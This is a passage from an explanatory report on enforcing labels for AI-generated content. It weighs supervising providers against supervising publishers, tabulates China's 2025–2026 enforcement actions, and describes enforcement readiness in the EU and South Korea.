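Supervising the companies that make generators is much cheaper for a regulator than supervising the people who use them. The regulator could make 100 pictures with each of 50 popular generators and check all 5,000 for marks. A missing mark would be strong evidence against the company, because the regulator made the picture itself and nobody else had a chance to remove the mark.

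Deterrence is also much easier. Suppose a large provider would save €1 million by not marking its output, and tests like these would catch it 90% of the time. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed only about €1.1 million, far below the EU's maximum.

Suppose a million publishers each post 100 items a year. Checking one item in every thousand would mean 100,000 cases a year. In each, the regulator would have to find out whether AI was used and whether the law required a label. For text, it might also have to find out whether an editor checked the facts. Complaints and tips can help it choose cases, but someone still has to investigate them.

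Supervising providers does not reach people who run open-source models on their own computers, and the Microsoft researchers expect malicious content from such models to have no marks. A regulator that concentrated on providers would therefore cover a great deal of ordinary AI content cheaply but miss some of the people most determined to deceive.

Platforms are another small group that a regulator can supervise, and China has relied on them heavily.

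### Penalties so far

China has disclosed several rounds of enforcement since its labelling rules took effect in September 2025:

| Date | What the authorities reported | How much of it concerned AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Warnings, orders to fix problems and app-store removals | All of it |
| February 2026 | Penalties for 13,421 accounts and removal of over 543,000 items | The main target, along with fabricated stories and impersonation |
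| April 2026 | Warnings and penalties over three ByteDance products | All of it |
| May 2026 | Penalties for more than 98,000 accounts | One of several violations |
| September 2026 | Removal of over 5.61 million items and action against more than 49,000 accounts | A small part of a campaign against AI misuse |

Digital Policy Alert's *China* records the November action, which was against mobile apps. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) gives the February figures. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls the February action the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory, and adds that it also covered Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat.

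The ByteDance case is the clearest example of supervising providers. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that inspections found labelling problems in the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. The authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered them to fix the problems and penalized the staff responsible. Reuters notes that the regulator gave no details of the penalties, so outsiders can't tell whether they were large enough to deter anyone.

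The biggest totals are the least informative about labels because they also count other violations. For the May case, *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) lists missing AI labels alongside failures to name news sources. The September campaign, described in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), also covered violent videos, harm to children and AI-run accounts that posed as real people. It also took action against more than 2,400 websites and apps.

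None of these reports gives the number of violations that the authorities missed, so we can't tell from them how likely violators are to be caught. They do show that a government can punish people over AI labels on a large scale without requiring signatures. But according to the September notice, the accounts in its examples were dealt with under both the law and user agreements. A platform enforcing its own terms doesn't have to prove its case the way a European regulator imposing a fine would.

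In the EU, no fine or formal investigation over a missing or false AI label seems to have become public by 5 December 2026. This is not very surprising, since the grace period for older AI systems ended only on 2 December and even the deployers' duties are only four months old (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Enforcement against deployers depends largely on national authorities, and some of them may not have been ready either. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported that experts also expected technical gaps and a lack of common standards to weaken enforcement.

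South Korea is unlikely to provide an early example of a fine either, because it has promised a year without fines, which runs until at least January 2027.
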